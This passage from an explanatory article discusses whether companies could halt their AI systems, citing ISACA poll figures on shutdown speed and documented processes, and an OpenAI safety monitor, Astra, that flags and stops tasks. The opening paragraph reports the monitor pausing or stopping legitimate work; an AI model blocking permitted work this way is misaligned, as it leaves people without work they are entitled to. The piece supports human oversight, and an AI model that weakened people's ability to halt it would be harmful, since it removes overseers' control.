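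Customers will also face smaller interruptions. OpenAI warned that Astra's safety checks may slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. If the monitor flags a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. If it flags a task sent by another company's software, the task stops. A firm that records how its staff respond to these interruptions will learn something about how it would cope with a longer halt.

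### Whether firms could stop their own AI

Some firms would struggle to halt AI even if they wanted to. ISACA (2026), an association for IT audit, governance and security professionals, asked more than 3,400 of them around the world how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system because of a security incident.

In ISACA's *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026), 56 per cent of respondents did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system, 32 per cent thought they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7 per cent thought it would take longer. Among European respondents, 59 per cent did not know and 21 per cent expected to manage it within half an hour (ISACA, 2026).

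Respondents who don't know how quickly their firm could stop its AI may work for one that could stop it in five minutes, because an auditor has no reason to know how to do it. But 39 per cent did not even know whether their organisation had a documented process for shutting AI down, according to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI* (2026), and managers would turn to these people in an emergency.

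The confident answers deserve more suspicion. Only 12 per cent of respondents told ISACA that their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI and tested it regularly. Even if all of them were among the 32 per cent who expected to finish a halt within an hour, at least a fifth of all respondents expected a speed that their organisation does not regularly test. The head of IT at the invented grocery company was just as sure of his backups until the facilitator asked when his staff had last used them.

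The poll also asked about halting a system during a security incident, which is easier because managers already have a reason to stop it. They might take much longer to halt a system that appears to be working well, as Fable did to most of its customers on the afternoon of 12 June. The poll did not ask what the organisation would do once the system was off, which is the more important question for a hospital or a bank.
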